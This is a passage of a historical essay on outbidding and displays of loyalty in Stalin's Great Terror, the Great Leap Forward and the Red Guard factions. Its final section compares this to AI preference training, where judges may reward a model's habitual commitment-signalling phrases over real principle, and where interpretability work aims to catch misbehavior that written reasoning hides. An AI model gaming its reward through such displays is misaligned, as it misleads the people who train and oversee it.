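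Goldman and Khlevniuk are partly describing different victims. Most of the people the NKVD killed were not party members or factory managers, and the police did not need a factory meeting to denounce former kulaks they had listed years earlier. Inside the party, local initiative mattered more. Robert Eikhe, the party chief of Western Siberia, ordered the police to arrest party members, usually with no evidence against them. Sergei Mironov, the regional NKVD chief, later testified that he had complained to Yezhov, who told him to comply.

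In a resolution of January 1938, the Central Committee condemned the mass expulsions. It blamed careerists who hoped to win promotion by getting others expelled, and frightened members who persecuted colleagues so that nobody could accuse them of lacking vigilance. Lezay had described much the same motives in France. But the resolution also let Stalin blame subordinates, as he had in 1930, for a campaign he had started.

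In January 1938 the leadership published a resolution against excessive expulsions from the party. Within two weeks it authorized another 48,000 executions of people outside the party elite. Moscow could hardly have slowed the expulsions while speeding up the executions if local zeal had been beyond its control.

### Order 00447

The largest of the mass operations began on 2 July 1937, when Stalin sent regional party and NKVD chiefs a Politburo decision about former kulaks and criminals who had returned home after serving their sentences. The chiefs had five days to report how many they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Mironov reported that Western Siberia had registered almost 26,000 people, including 10,924 to shoot. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader in Moscow, reported 41,305 for Moscow province, including 8,500 to shoot.

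Yezhov then called the NKVD chiefs to a meeting in Moscow on 16 July. No transcript exists, and two participants later gave conflicting accounts. Mironov said that Yezhov threatened chiefs who showed "operational inertness," that the NKVD arrested several of them within days, and that the others went home depressed. Aleksandr Uspensky, the chief in Orenburg, said that his colleagues "tried to surpass each other" with gigantic figures.

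Both men were prisoners when they spoke in 1939, and they had strong reasons to blame Yezhov or their colleagues. Jansen and Petrov also found errors in Mironov's story. The NKVD did not arrest the Omsk chief, Salyn, until 10 August, and it promoted two others whom Yezhov had supposedly threatened. But it did arrest several regional chiefs in July, so those at the meeting had reason to be afraid. Fear and rivalry may have worked together, since a frightened chief could reassure Yezhov by offering a larger number than the man beside him.

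Yezhov signed Order 00447 on 30 July, and the Politburo approved it the next day. Paul Gregory's chapter *The Great Terror* goes through its terms:

- The targets were former kulaks, criminals, clergy, members of banned parties and other "anti-Soviet elements." People who had already served a sentence were not exempt.
- The first category was to be shot, and the second was to spend eight to ten years in camps or prisons.
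- Each of 65 regions, one of which was the labor camp system, received limits for both categories. They totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 imprisonments.
- A troika, or three-man tribunal, would decide each case. Troikas usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and a prosecutor, and the accused did not appear before them.
- Regional chiefs had no authority to exceed their limits, but they could send Yezhov a request for higher ones, with reasons.

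The operation was to begin in most regions on 5 August and last four months. Gregory calculates that this meant 883 executions a day, assuming a five-day working week.

Moscow's first limits were lower than some of the figures the regions had offered. Western Siberia was allowed 5,000 executions, less than half the number Mironov had reported, and Yezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) gave Moscow province 5,000 instead of Khrushchev's 8,500. But Mironov had already told his officers they could exceed the figure of 10,800 executions he then expected, and could arrest 20,000 people and sort them out later. By early October his region's troika had sentenced almost 14,000 people to death.

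### Requests for higher limits

Gregory points out that Soviet factory managers rarely asked for higher production targets, whereas regional police and party chiefs repeatedly asked for higher limits. In his reading, the chiefs concluded that failing to ask would look like inertia or even sympathy with the enemy. Yezhov encouraged this belief. In October 1937 he told the new NKVD chief in Smolensk that he could have whatever limits he needed, and that it was "better too far than not far enough."

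A factory manager who promised more steel had to find ore, fuel and workers, but a police chief who promised more enemies could produce them by torturing prisoners into confessing. A request to pursue more enemies was therefore an easy way to show zeal. Cynics could make such requests as easily as fanatics, so the requests revealed little about who was loyal.

Omsk, Ukraine and Belorussia show how much the figures could change. The table combines the July limits with increases and requests listed in *Dealing with "Anti-Soviet Elements"* (Bukovsky Archives), part of a collection of party documents that the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky acquired in the early 1990s. Ukraine's July limit comes from *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* (The Dmitriev Affair).

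| Region | Executions allowed in July 1937 | Later increases and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Omsk | 1,000 | Stalin raises the limit to 8,000; 3,000 more executions approved on 31 January 1938; request for another 1,000 before the Politburo on 10 May 1938 |
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 6,000 more executions approved on 31 January 1938; request for 30,000 more people granted on 17 February 1938 |
| Belorussia | 2,000 | 1,500 more executions approved on 31 January 1938; request for 2,000 executions and 3,000 other arrests on 17 July 1938 |

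Omsk's limit on death sentences was low at first. Salyn, the NKVD chief there, reportedly protested at the July meeting against the whole system of limits, though the source is an NKVD officer who was not present and heard about it from his superior. Yezhov dismissed Salyn a week after the meeting. By 10 December, under his successors, the Omsk troika had sentenced 11,050 people to death, and the new chief asked Moscow to approve the last 50 sentences, which were over the limit. Officials elsewhere who watched this could see that a chief was more likely to keep his job by exceeding the limits than by objecting to them.

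The largest of these increases was Ukraine's, at 30,000. Bukovsky Archives' *Great Terror in Ukraine* (2016) gives the Politburo's resolution, which does not divide the number between executions and imprisonment. Jansen and Petrov think the number most likely referred to executions. Yezhov visited Kiev that month, so he may have prompted the request as much as the local police did.

Bukovsky Archives' *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) contains one of the regional leaders' telegrams. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo raised the limits on how many people 22 regions could execute or imprison, and told the rest, including Gorky, to finish by 15 February. On the night of 4 February Gorky's party secretary, Yuly Kaganovich, wired Stalin that the troika had sentenced 9,600 people and completed its work. He asked for 3,000 more executions, 2,000 more imprisonments and an extension until 20 March.

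Kaganovich could have stopped without disobeying anyone, so the telegram is good evidence that he was eager. But he justified the request by reporting up to 9,000 anti-Soviet kulaks on the region's register and did not mention what other regions had done, so he may simply have had a backlog. Order 00447 told interrogators to uncover every prisoner's "criminal ties." If each prisoner named two people under torture, every group of arrests would produce a list twice as long, and the police would keep using up their limits even if their chief had no rivals.

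Some officials enjoyed the competition. One NKVD officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when he and his colleagues heard that they ranked second in the country for destroying enemies in 1937. In Karelia, departments competed to fill their limits. Jansen and Petrov regard this rivalry as normal in any mass campaign and doubt that it changed the course of the repression. The dates and amounts of many requests for higher limits survive, so a historian could test this by checking whether regions made such requests soon after their neighbors' limits rose.

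### How many people the order killed

Regional requests and Moscow's approvals raised the share of victims sentenced to death, which was 28 percent under the original limits. According to Jansen and Petrov, the troikas eventually sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them (50 percent) to death. There were about five times as many executions as the original limits allowed, and about twice as many imprisonments.

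Gregory's much higher figure of 681,000 executions under this one order appears to be the official total for all the repression of the period. Khlevniuk reports about 740,000 death sentences in cases of every kind from October 1936 to November 1938, which he says is about 8.5 percent above the official count. That implies an official count of roughly 682,000, almost exactly Gregory's number.

The best figure for deaths under Order 00447 alone is about 387,000, which Jansen and Petrov's counts also support. They list another 247,157 death sentences in the "national operations," which the NKVD directed against Poles, Germans and other minorities with supposed ties to hostile states. Together these make about 634,000, and courts sentenced other people separately. Gregory himself later gave a similar total for the whole purge, writing in the Hoover Institution's *What the 'Great Terror' Taught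 Autocrats* that 687,000 people had been shot by the time Stalin ended it.

The national operations had no limits for regions to raise, yet almost three-quarters of those sentenced were condemned to death, a higher proportion than where limits applied. Regional chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked, though for most of the period Moscow had to confirm the sentences. Mass killing therefore did not require competition over limits, although chiefs could still compete over the number of arrests.

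### Did regional leaders push Stalin into it?

The American historian J. Arch Getty argues that much of the pressure for mass killing came from regional party secretaries. As Khlevniuk summarizes the argument, the 1936 constitution gave the vote back to former kulaks and others the regime had excluded, and Stalin planned elections with more than one candidate. The secretaries feared they would lose, so they made Stalin abandon the contested elections and pressed him to approve mass repression that would remove their opponents and protect their positions. Getty's main evidence is a Politburo decision of 28 June 1937, several days before the national request for numbers. It let a troika in Western Siberia, Eikhe's region, sentence exiled kulaks to death.

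Khlevniuk replies that nobody has found evidence that Stalin intended a real contest, or that the secretaries could dictate anything to him. By July 1937 Moscow had removed 24 of the 58 regional and republican first secretaries, and usually had them arrested and shot. It removed 11 more that month and almost all the rest by the end of the year. Khlevniuk also traces the Western Siberian case to Moscow. In June, Yezhov's deputy told Mironov that Yezhov attached great importance to finding an underground rebel network there. Mironov fabricated the material, Yezhov forwarded it to Stalin, and Eikhe supported the resulting request.

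Khlevniuk is a harsh critic of Getty, and his summary may leave out some of the best points in Getty's favor. But the two accounts imply different things about the requests for higher limits. If secretaries wanted to eliminate hostile voters, they should have sent most of the requests themselves, and the requests should have declined after the national election of 12 December 1937. However, the police made the later requests from Ukraine, Omsk and Belorussia. The increase of 31 January 1938 came seven weeks after the election, and between February and August the Politburo approved almost 90,000 more victims. The individual republics held elections in June 1938, but Belorussia asked for another increase in July, after those elections had also ended.

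Requests for higher limits followed Moscow's encouragement, and the killing stopped when Moscow ordered it to, as would be expected if Moscow was in charge. Jansen and Petrov report that increases brought the authorized total to about 753,000. The number of people sentenced was only about 2 percent higher. Some regions exceeded their limits, but most kept to them. In November 1938 Stalin ended the operations with a single order, and the troikas stopped work. He then blamed the excesses on the NKVD.

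This evidence supports Khlevniuk's view of who controlled the terror, but it does not explain why officials asked for more. Khlevniuk describes them as terrified people trying to save their lives by showing absolute devotion. That is compatible with outbidding if the officials measured their devotion against other people's. Ellman (2010) takes a middle position in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447*, arguing that the regions influenced the choice of targets, the size of the limits and the extension of deadlines, but played a "significant, but subordinate, role."

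Rivalry among subordinates also cannot explain why Stalin wanted the operations. Khlevniuk emphasizes Stalin's fear of war. Germany and Japan had signed a pact against the Communist International in November 1936, and Japan attacked China in July 1937. Stalin was following the civil war in Spain closely, and told his military council in June 1937 that conspirators wanted to create "a second Spain" in the Soviet Union. Getty objected that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign threat, but the orders for the national operations, issued in the same weeks, refer repeatedly to foreign spies. Fear of a wartime revolt can explain why Stalin authorized mass killing, and competition among officials can help explain why they carried it out so eagerly.

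### A formal model of mass purges

Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass purges*, model a ruler who creates competition among subordinates who work separately. The ruler wants them to work hard and wants to replace those who are not committed to him, but he cannot observe commitment, so he must judge them by their results. In an earlier version, *Mass Purges* (2016), they explain that the purge links everyone's fate, so how hard one member works depends on how active all the others are, which they call the "pool size effect."

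Suppose that 100 officials have separate tasks and the ruler intends to purge 20 of them, starting with those who fail. If 40 fail, each official who failed has a 50 percent chance of surviving. If everyone works harder and only 25 fail, that chance falls to 20 percent, although their failures are no worse than before. If only 15 fail, the ruler will also purge five officials who succeeded.

This example fixes the number of victims to keep the arithmetic simple, but in the model the ruler decides how many people to purge. Montagnes and Wolton find that in a mild purge it is clear who is at risk, but in a violent one no level of performance guarantees safety. More violence always improves performance, but it helps the ruler choose better subordinates only up to a point. This is probably because people with no commitment work as hard as the committed when the punishment is terrible enough,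 so the ruler can no longer identify the committed by their results. The share of subordinates he purges can also fall as violence increases, perhaps because fear leaves fewer failures to punish.

Several careers fit the result about safety. Mironov, who had sent many people to their deaths, was under arrest by January 1939. Uspensky and Yezhov were arrested soon after, and Yezhov was executed in 1940. But Gregory suggests that the 937 NKVD employees arrested after the terror suffered mainly for their links to superiors who had fallen from favor. Stalin also needed people to blame. He may have had these men killed because of whom they had served and what they knew, with little regard for their performance.

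The model assumes that the ruler can at least recognize success, and in 1937 success often meant a large number of invented conspiracies. An official who produced them had shown that he would lie and torture on request, so Stalin could learn something about his obedience but little about his beliefs. In a later extension of the model, *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath find a similar failure of selection. If officials expect the ruler to catch any theft and therefore stop stealing until the purge is over, the purge leaves a larger proportion of corrupt people in office.

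### Grain and promotion in the Great Leap Forward

Some Soviet officials requested higher limits because they feared for their lives and others because they hoped for promotion, so the two motives are hard to separate. China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialization that Mao launched in 1958, seemed to offer a clearer test of ambition. Provincial leaders claimed impossible harvests and took grain that peasants needed to eat, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Some provinces took far more grain than others.

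In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) looked for an explanation in the ranks of the provincial leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternates, one rank below. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, reproduces an account of the reasoning. Full members had little hope of rising further, because the next rank was the Politburo, which had only about 20 members, most of them veterans of the party's early struggles. Alternates could still gain the power and privileges of full membership. If ambition caused the excess, alternates should have taken more grain than full members.

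According to Kung and Chen, the rate of excess procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternates. This corresponded to about 1.11 extra deaths per 1,000 people, or roughly 33,000 a year in a province of 30 million. Political rank alone accounted for 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

Alternates may also have differed from full members in age, experience or the kind of province they governed. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) tries to account for this by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups. These leaders should be similar in most other respects, so a sudden difference in procurement at the line is more likely to come from membership itself. The difference near the line was about three times as large as the average one. That would make sense if the alternates closest to promotion had the most to gain from impressing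 Mao, although few leaders can have been that close.

The original result is now in serious doubt. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the *American Political Science Review*'s editors warned that the 2011 article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include misreported statistical models and wrongly compiled or calculated indicators. The journal did not require data to be deposited when it published the article, and Kung and Chen told the editors that the original data were no longer available.

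The 2011 estimates therefore cannot show how many deaths career incentives caused. Even sound estimates would show only that officials with more to gain took more grain, which an ambitious leader might do without knowing what his rivals had taken.

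## Rival factions loyal to one leader: the Red Guards, 1966–1968

Like the provincial leaders in the Great Leap study, Chinese high school students could get ahead by impressing their superiors, but with political devotion instead of grain. In *Competitive Comrades* (1982), the American political scientist Susan Shirk called their schools a virtuocracy, a system that awards opportunities for political virtue. Her study covered 1960 to 1966. Americans could not enter China when she did the research, so she relied on refugees who had swum from the mainland to Hong Kong, as she recalled in the Tocqueville Center's *Interview with Susan Shirk*.

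### Competing for places before 1966

In his 2016 lecture *Turmoil at the Grassroots in China's Cultural Revolution*, based largely on interviews he began in the 1970s, Unger describes three criteria for university admission. The first was a national examination, and the second was a class label based on the father's occupation before the Communists took power in 1949. The third was political activism, which in practice meant membership of the Communist Youth League.

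Students could not change their labels, and because the examination was national, they gained little by outscoring a classmate. But they competed directly with classmates for League membership, since each classroom had a small annual quota and, by senior high school, the existing members largely decided who got in. An ambitious student therefore had to look more devoted than his classmates. Some filled diaries with revolutionary sentiment and left them open where others would see them.

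Anyone could write such a diary, so it proved little. Unger's interviewees said that their own and other people's efforts had embarrassed them, and many had longed for a chance to prove their sincerity in some grander way. This fits signal inflation, although the interviews don't show whether the displays grew from year to year.

Shirk argues that the competition made students cynical and alienated them from the state. Activists showed their virtue partly by criticizing and reporting on classmates, so other students kept their distance from them and turned to friends for refuge. A former university student from Kunming told Unger that activists there were opportunists who betrayed others to get ahead. In Willer and colleagues' experiment, strangers saw people who punished a dissenter as sincere. Chinese students had known their activists for years, which may explain why they were more suspicious.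 The refugees Shirk interviewed may have been unusually disillusioned, though, since they had risked their lives to leave.

### The dispute over inherited class

The labels divided families into three broad groups. "Red" families were those of Communist officials and soldiers, industrial workers and poor peasants. Professionals, clerks and peasants who had owned some land were "middling." Landlords, capitalists and people whom the party had punished were "bad," and children inherited the label.

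At elite schools, the children of officials competed with the children of professionals, who generally did better in examinations. When students from middling class backgrounds tried to show their devotion, red classmates scoffed that such students had no reason to be grateful to the party. Youth League policy shifted toward favoring red students in the mid-1960s, which frustrated the others. It partly shifted back in 1965, which angered the red students.

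The first Red Guard groups admitted only students from red families. Outbidding requires a display that rivals can exceed, and family background is fixed at birth, so the rule protected officials' children from students who might have outdone them in zeal. Yu Luoke, a young worker, attacked inherited status in a student tabloid in early 1967. The authorities banned the tabloid that April and condemned him to death in 1970.

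By then students from middling class backgrounds had formed Red Guard groups of their own. Once Mao had turned the campaign against party leaders, these students eagerly accused local officials, including many of their red schoolmates' parents.

Chan, Rosen and Unger's *Students and Class Warfare* (1980) examined who joined which faction in the southern city of Guangzhou. The researchers asked 74 former high school students, by then living in Hong Kong, to recall the family background and faction of every classmate, about 2,200 students in all. Among officials' children, 73 percent had joined the Loyalists, who defended the party hierarchy. Among students from educated families of middling class status, 61 percent had joined the Rebels. Working-class students split almost evenly, with 40 percent joining the Loyalists and 34 percent the Rebels.

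A race to look devoted does not explain these large differences, because students on both sides claimed to be Mao's most faithful followers. The differences fit better with each group fighting for the definition of loyalty that suited it. But the survey relies on what emigrants remembered, roughly a decade later, about some 30 classmates each. A respondent who remembered a classmate's background but not his faction might have guessed the faction from the background, which would exaggerate the pattern.

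Fear of punishment also affected who took part. Most students with bad class labels stayed out of the factions, but only 8 percent of officials' children did. According to Unger, students from red families expected their labels to protect them if their side lost.

### August 1966

*Student Attacks Against Teachers* (Wang 2001) describes the violence in schools in detail, based on interviews with hundreds of former students and teachers. On 5 August 1966, pupils at a girls' school in Beijing attacked three vice-principals and two deans with nail-spiked clubs and boiling water. Bian Zhongyun, the first vice-principal, died, becoming the first educator in Beijing whom students beat to death during the Cultural Revolution.

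Wang found that students had attacked teachers in all 96 schools she investigated, and she identified 27 educators who died from beatings. She learned about the schools through her contacts, so they are not a random sample. But when she asked internet users in 1994 to name a school without such violence, nobody did.

According to official statistics from 1980, cited in the online encyclopedia article *Red August*, Red Guards killed 1,772 people in Beijing in August and September 1966. They also ransacked 33,695 homes and forced 85,196 families out of the city. In the rural district of Daxing, massacres killed 325 people between 27 August and 1 September.

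Some of the violence looks like competitive display. On 19 August students from three schools whipped and kicked more than twenty educators on a stage before thousands of people. In a jail that students set up at Beijing's Sixth Middle School, they wrote "Long Live the Red Terror" on the wall and later repainted the words with victims' blood. Students also forced some teachers to beat one another, so taking part in a beating did not always show what a person believed or even hoped to gain.

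However, the attack on Bian and similar attacks came when Red Guard organizations were only beginning to spread, so the attackers had few organized rivals to outdo. Permission from above explains the timing at least as well as outbidding does. Mao greeted the Red Guards at the rally of 18 August, and later that month the leadership ordered the police and army not to interfere with them. The China Project's *Mao's Cultural Revolution turns deadly* (2023) also attributes the spread of the violence to this support.

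Violence also did not secure the early Red Guards' position. Unger says Mao came to think the campaign was getting stuck in attacks on powerless teachers and people with bad labels. If the students were competing to please him, many had attacked people he did not want the campaign to focus on.

### How the work teams divided Beijing's universities

University students split for other reasons. Walder (2006), in *Ambiguity and Choice in Political Movements*, reconstructed what the work teams sent to the campuses in June 1966 did at 22 universities, which had 71 percent of Beijing's university students. A team protected the university's leadership throughout June and July at only two of them, and at 13 the teams ended up purging it. The team at Beijing University put two-thirds of 694 officials into its two worst categories, one for those who had to be removed and the other for enemies of the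 people. Scholars had once assumed that the teams protected university officials, and therefore that students with a stake in the system supported the teams and outsiders opposed them.

Where the leadership had fallen, students who had been close to it could not gain by defending it. They could show loyalty by obeying the work team, which claimed to speak for Mao, or by denouncing their former patrons more violently than the team allowed. Walder thinks the second course often brought students into conflict with the teams unintentionally. Even his account therefore has room for outbidding from fear, which Lezay saw in France, but such fear does not predict which of two similar students would obey and which would rebel.

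Walder's evidence that similar students chose opposite sides is good but incomplete. At the Beijing Aeronautics Institute, 90 percent of the more than 200 people whom the work team condemned for opposing it reportedly came from red families. At the Foreign Languages Institute, two-thirds of the 892 targets came from red families, and more than 80 percent belonged to the party or the Youth League. These figures show that the opponents were not outsiders, but we would need the same figures for the work teams' supporters to know whether the two sides had the same composition. Many of the figures also come from the opponents' own publications, whose writers had good reason to stress their red origins.

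Rival factions could also hold similar doctrines. Tan Lifu, a student at Beijing Industrial University and the son of a high official, gave a well-known speech in August 1966 defending the party's preference for students from red families, and historians treated him as a typical conservative. Walder's *Tan Lifu* (2004) found that his rivals advocated much the same policy on class and were also led by children of revolutionary officials.

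When Mao withdrew the work teams, they left their student supporters, known as the majority faction, in charge. The teams had compiled files accusing their opponents, the minority faction, of serious political crimes. The minority faction wanted the charges reversed because a bad file could ruin a student's future. They pursued team leaders into the ministries that had sent them, demanded apologies and the files, and in several cases occupied the offices for weeks.

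These raids gave the minority a reputation for radicalism. If Walder is right, the minority was trying to recover damaging documents, and a historian who ranked factions by boldness would mistake this for an attempt to look more revolutionary. The majority had not clashed with the work teams and had less reason to pursue them.

The raids also suited Mao, who wanted to extend the purge to higher officials. In October 1966 his allies publicly backed the minority, and the majority faction collapsed. The minority had raided the ministries to protect itself, but other students could now see that attacking powerful people might bring Mao's support, and ambitious ones could follow its example.

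### Conviction and moderation at Tsinghua

For *Passion, Reflection, and Survival*, Zheng (2006) interviewed former Red Guard leaders and activists from Tsinghua University. She thinks Walder gives too little weight to their beliefs. Her best-known subject is Kuai Dafu, a chemical engineering student from a poor peasant family. In June 1966, Kuai questioned whether Mao had really sent the university's work team, and the team locked him up. By December he was leading most of Tsinghua's students.

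Zheng's strongest evidence concerns students who joined the opposition although they had no need to clear their names. On 8 August a dozen students formed a group to demand justice for Kuai and others like him. The work team had not persecuted the group's leaders, and the students it had left in charge far outnumbered the group. On 24 August those students' Red Guards brought in allies from middle schools, tore down their opponents' posters and beat some of them. They also whipped university officials and made them carry heavy stones. The violence repelled many students and drove them toward the opposition.

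Kuai's supporters then divided. He led the Jinggangshan Corps, named after Mao's early guerrilla base, and its radicals wanted to smash the old Tsinghua completely. In April 1967 some former allies founded a more moderate group, the April Fourteenth faction, which argued that most of the university's officials were good and should have a place in its new government. Students' responses to the work team cannot explain the split, because some leaders on both sides had suffered under the team.

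The new moderate faction grew from about 700 members in mid-April to about 2,000 by the end of May, which would not be expected if students had simply rewarded the most radical bid. The faction attracted students who had held positions under the old leadership, so background mattered more here than it had in 1966. But Zheng also describes members who defended the old system even though it had put them at a disadvantage, which is harder to attribute to self-interest.

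Both factions could quote Mao. Kuai's followers cited his call for continuous revolution to justify further attacks on officials, while the moderates cited his call for an alliance with revolutionary officials to defend them. Ji Peng, a former participant, recalled that both sides had "found ammunition in Mao's statements." Walder said on the website Rorotoko that each side thought it was doing what Mao wanted.

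A leader who gave clear rulings could have settled many of these disputes, as Robespierre had at the Jacobin Club. Mao intervened often, but he kept changing what he asked for.

### Armed fighting and the cost of defeat

When Mao ordered the army to support the left in January 1967, he did not say which groups he meant. Some commanders made mass arrests of rebels who resisted them, so in April new orders forbade arrests and the use of force. In July a regional commander in central China defied those orders, and radicals in Beijing called on rebels to "drag out" disloyal officers. By early September Mao had turned against some of these radicals and was telling rebels to return their weapons to the army. A faction that supported its local commander could therefore claim Mao's approval in February, struggle to do so in July and claim it again in September.

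*Generating a Violent Insurgency* (Walder and Chu, 2020) uses histories of 2,246 cities and counties, 97 percent of local jurisdictions, to study how the resulting factions formed and fought. The histories record 3,943 armed clashes between factions in 1967 and 1968.

In Walder and Chu's account, the opposing sides formed when rebels overthrew local governments. The coalition that took over a city never included every rebel group, and those it left out denounced the takeover as a sham. The army then had to recognize one side's claim. The groups it favored defended it and the others turned against it, even though both had recently wanted to overthrow the same officials.

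Disputes over who had won power seem to have mattered more in the formation of factions than the arrival of soldiers alone. Of the localities that had experienced both a rebel takeover and military intervention by March 1967, 88 percent eventually reported opposing factions, compared with 60 percent of those that had experienced neither. Military intervention without a takeover did not make factions form significantly faster.

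The fighting became less frequent but deadlier. From July to September 1967 the histories record 2,050 rebel actions and 4,207 deaths, or about two deaths per action. From May to July 1968 they record 967 actions and 7,690 deaths, or about eight per action. Better reporting may explain part of this increase, because many entries gave no casualty figures and Walder and Chu counted those as zero. Among actions with reported deaths, the average roughly doubled, from 7.9 to 16.3.

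Walder and Chu also divided localities by how long their conflicts lasted, measured from the rebel takeover to the creation of new governments for both the province and the locality. They then divided each conflict into three periods and calculated the average number of deaths per rebel action:

| Length of conflict | Early period | Middle period | Late period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (median 14 months) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
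| Medium (median 18 months) | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Long (median 21 months) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 10.1 |

In a statistical model that adjusted for population and for whether a place was urban, expected monthly deaths rose 16 percent with each additional month of conflict, which compounds to almost six times as many over a year. In a second version that allowed the growth rate to change over time, deaths peaked at 16 months and then declined.

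Walder and Chu attribute the escalation to the growing danger of defeat. At first, the losers gave up only a share of power. After months of killing, they could expect revenge, especially if the commander they had fought was about to head the new government. Neither side could trust the other to spare it, so both kept fighting for at least a stalemate.

The losers had reason to be afraid. In one county in Guangxi, a southern region where one faction won decisively, a historian counted 1,262 deaths. About two-thirds of the dead had links to the losing faction, most of the others came from families with bad labels, and only four belonged to the winning side. In Shaanxi province, where new army units arrived in July 1968, both factions won seats on 80 percent of the new committees in counties where rebels had held out until then. Every county committee formed earlier had members from only one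 faction. Later campaigns to restore order killed more than twice as many people where a single faction dominated.

These cases make fear of defeat a credible explanation for the escalation, but the national figures do not prove it. Factions had better weapons and training in 1968, and a battle with rifles will usually kill more people than one with spears, whatever the fighters expect to happen if they lose. Walder and Chu reply that better weapons and training explain how factions fought, not why they were willing to bear the losses. That is a fair point about motive, but the number of deaths per action still depends on weapons and training as well as on the fighters' determination.

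The model also does not adjust for the calendar date. Most takeovers happened in January and February 1967, so conflicts usually reached their sixteenth month in the spring or early summer of 1968. The apparent effect of a conflict's length may therefore be the effect of something that happened nationally in 1968. The result held for most of the starting points Walder and Chu tried, but it was not statistically significant when they counted from the first recorded rebel action.

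Fighting between factions also caused only a minority of the deaths. Walder estimates that about 250,000 people died in it, while close to a million died in military operations against stubborn rebels and in the persecutions that followed. Neither competition in zeal nor fear of losing to a rival can directly explain the deaths the state caused.

### Zeal and the fear of losing

The clearest act of outbidding at Tsinghua came from the moderate April Fourteenth faction. In August 1967 both factions were protesting outside the British diplomatic mission in Beijing over Britain's treatment of Hong Kong residents. On 22 August, members of the moderate faction helped burn the mission down. Zheng reports that many in the faction had doubts but that competition from Kuai's corps pushed it into taking part. Central leaders were calling for militancy, and the moderates did not want to appear backward.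 Their actions had become more extreme, though their stated program was still the milder of the two.

The quarrel over seats on Tsinghua's new governing committee is more consistent with fear of losing. In May 1967, Vice-Premier Xie Fuzhi proposed giving Kuai's side seven seats and the moderates six. The moderates rejected the plan because they expected the committee to have the power to eliminate its opponents, and a majority of one would be enough to use it. One of their leaders, Shen Ruhuai, told a secret meeting that either the fish would die or the net would tear, an idiom for a fight to the death.

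When Mao sent workers and soldiers into Tsinghua on 27 July 1968, the outnumbered moderates welcomed them. Walder and Chu's theory predicts that the weaker side will be relieved when a third party arrives who can protect it. Kuai was close to victory, and his followers opened fire, killing five workers and wounding 731. His resistance is easier to attribute to ambition, although after a hundred days of fighting he may also have feared what a revived opposition would do to him.

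He wired Mao for help against an unknown "black hand" that had sent the workers. At a meeting early the next morning, Mao said that he himself was the black hand.

The students calmed down soon after the workers took control, and many turned their attention to job assignments. This fits both explanations, because the students no longer had to fear the other faction, and the leader whose favor they had sought no longer wanted them to fight.

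### What former participants remember

Former Red Guards rarely say they competed for status. Many of the students Unger interviewed in the 1970s said they had wanted to prove their sincerity and had believed they were fighting evil. These accounts are compatible with outbidding, because people can try to outdo their rivals while believing every word they say, but less compatible with the idea that most Red Guards were only pretending. However, people who admit to having fought as teenagers have an obvious reason to credit idealism rather than ambition.

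Walder and Zheng may disagree partly because they used different sources. Walder's 2006 study relied mainly on posters, pamphlets and records from the time, in which factions argued about accusations and who deserved power. Zheng interviewed people decades later, when the files no longer threatened them and their ideals were easier to talk about. She also concentrated on leaders and activists because she believed ordinary followers changed sides as political conditions changed. She therefore provides little evidence of conviction among those followers, who made up most of the membership.

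Documents from the time have their own bias. Unger found that Red Guards kept personal grievances out of their newsletters because good revolutionaries were not supposed to have any. Preference falsification is hard to detect in such material, and diaries may be no better, since some students wrote them for others to see.

The largest gap concerns the violence of August 1966. Wang checked dates against personal and school records and compared accounts of the same events, but several people who had taken part in beatings refused to talk to her or did so reluctantly. Victims were also sometimes unable or unwilling to help. Students had forced teachers to sing a song in which the teachers called themselves "ox-ghosts" and "snake-demons." The teachers told Wang they remembered only its first line, so she had to get the rest from former students.

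## Whether AI training rewards displays of commitment

The Chinese students who left revolutionary diaries open for classmates to find knew that nobody could check what they felt. Judges in preference training similarly have difficulty telling whether a model's answer reflects principle or a habit of using phrases that judges tend to prefer, since the two can look the same.

However, developers can examine a model's values in ways the Jacobins could not examine one another's. They can put the same model through thousands of invented situations, changing one detail at a time, while the Jacobins could only watch what Danton happened to do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They hope to catch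 misbehavior that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This work has become more urgent because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the reasoning they do write less informative.

The judge in training is usually a reward model, which doesn't change while it scores answers, so a phrase doesn't lose value through repetition as it might with a club audience. Answers are ranked against each other, as members were in the clubs, but both usually come from the same model, and training makes the worse one less likely. Nobody expels the model, and it has no rival to displace unless developers make models compete for an audience. Selection also happens far more often. The Jacobins examined a member once or twice in their purifying ballots, but a developer can collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so even a slight preference among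 the judges can have a large effect.

### From pairwise choices to drift

Developers usually assume that each answer has a score, r, and that judges tend to pick the answer with the higher one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

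If answer 1 scores one point higher, judges pick it 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show which of two answers displays more commitment, but not whether either displays enough.

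The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize

average score − β × divergence from the reference model.

Barron and colleagues used the same divergence to measure how surprising a speech was. Here it is calculated with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. The number β sets how heavily the developer penalizes departures from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

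This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer a probability of

reference probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. High-scoring answers become more common, but an answer that the reference model would never have given still has a probability of zero.

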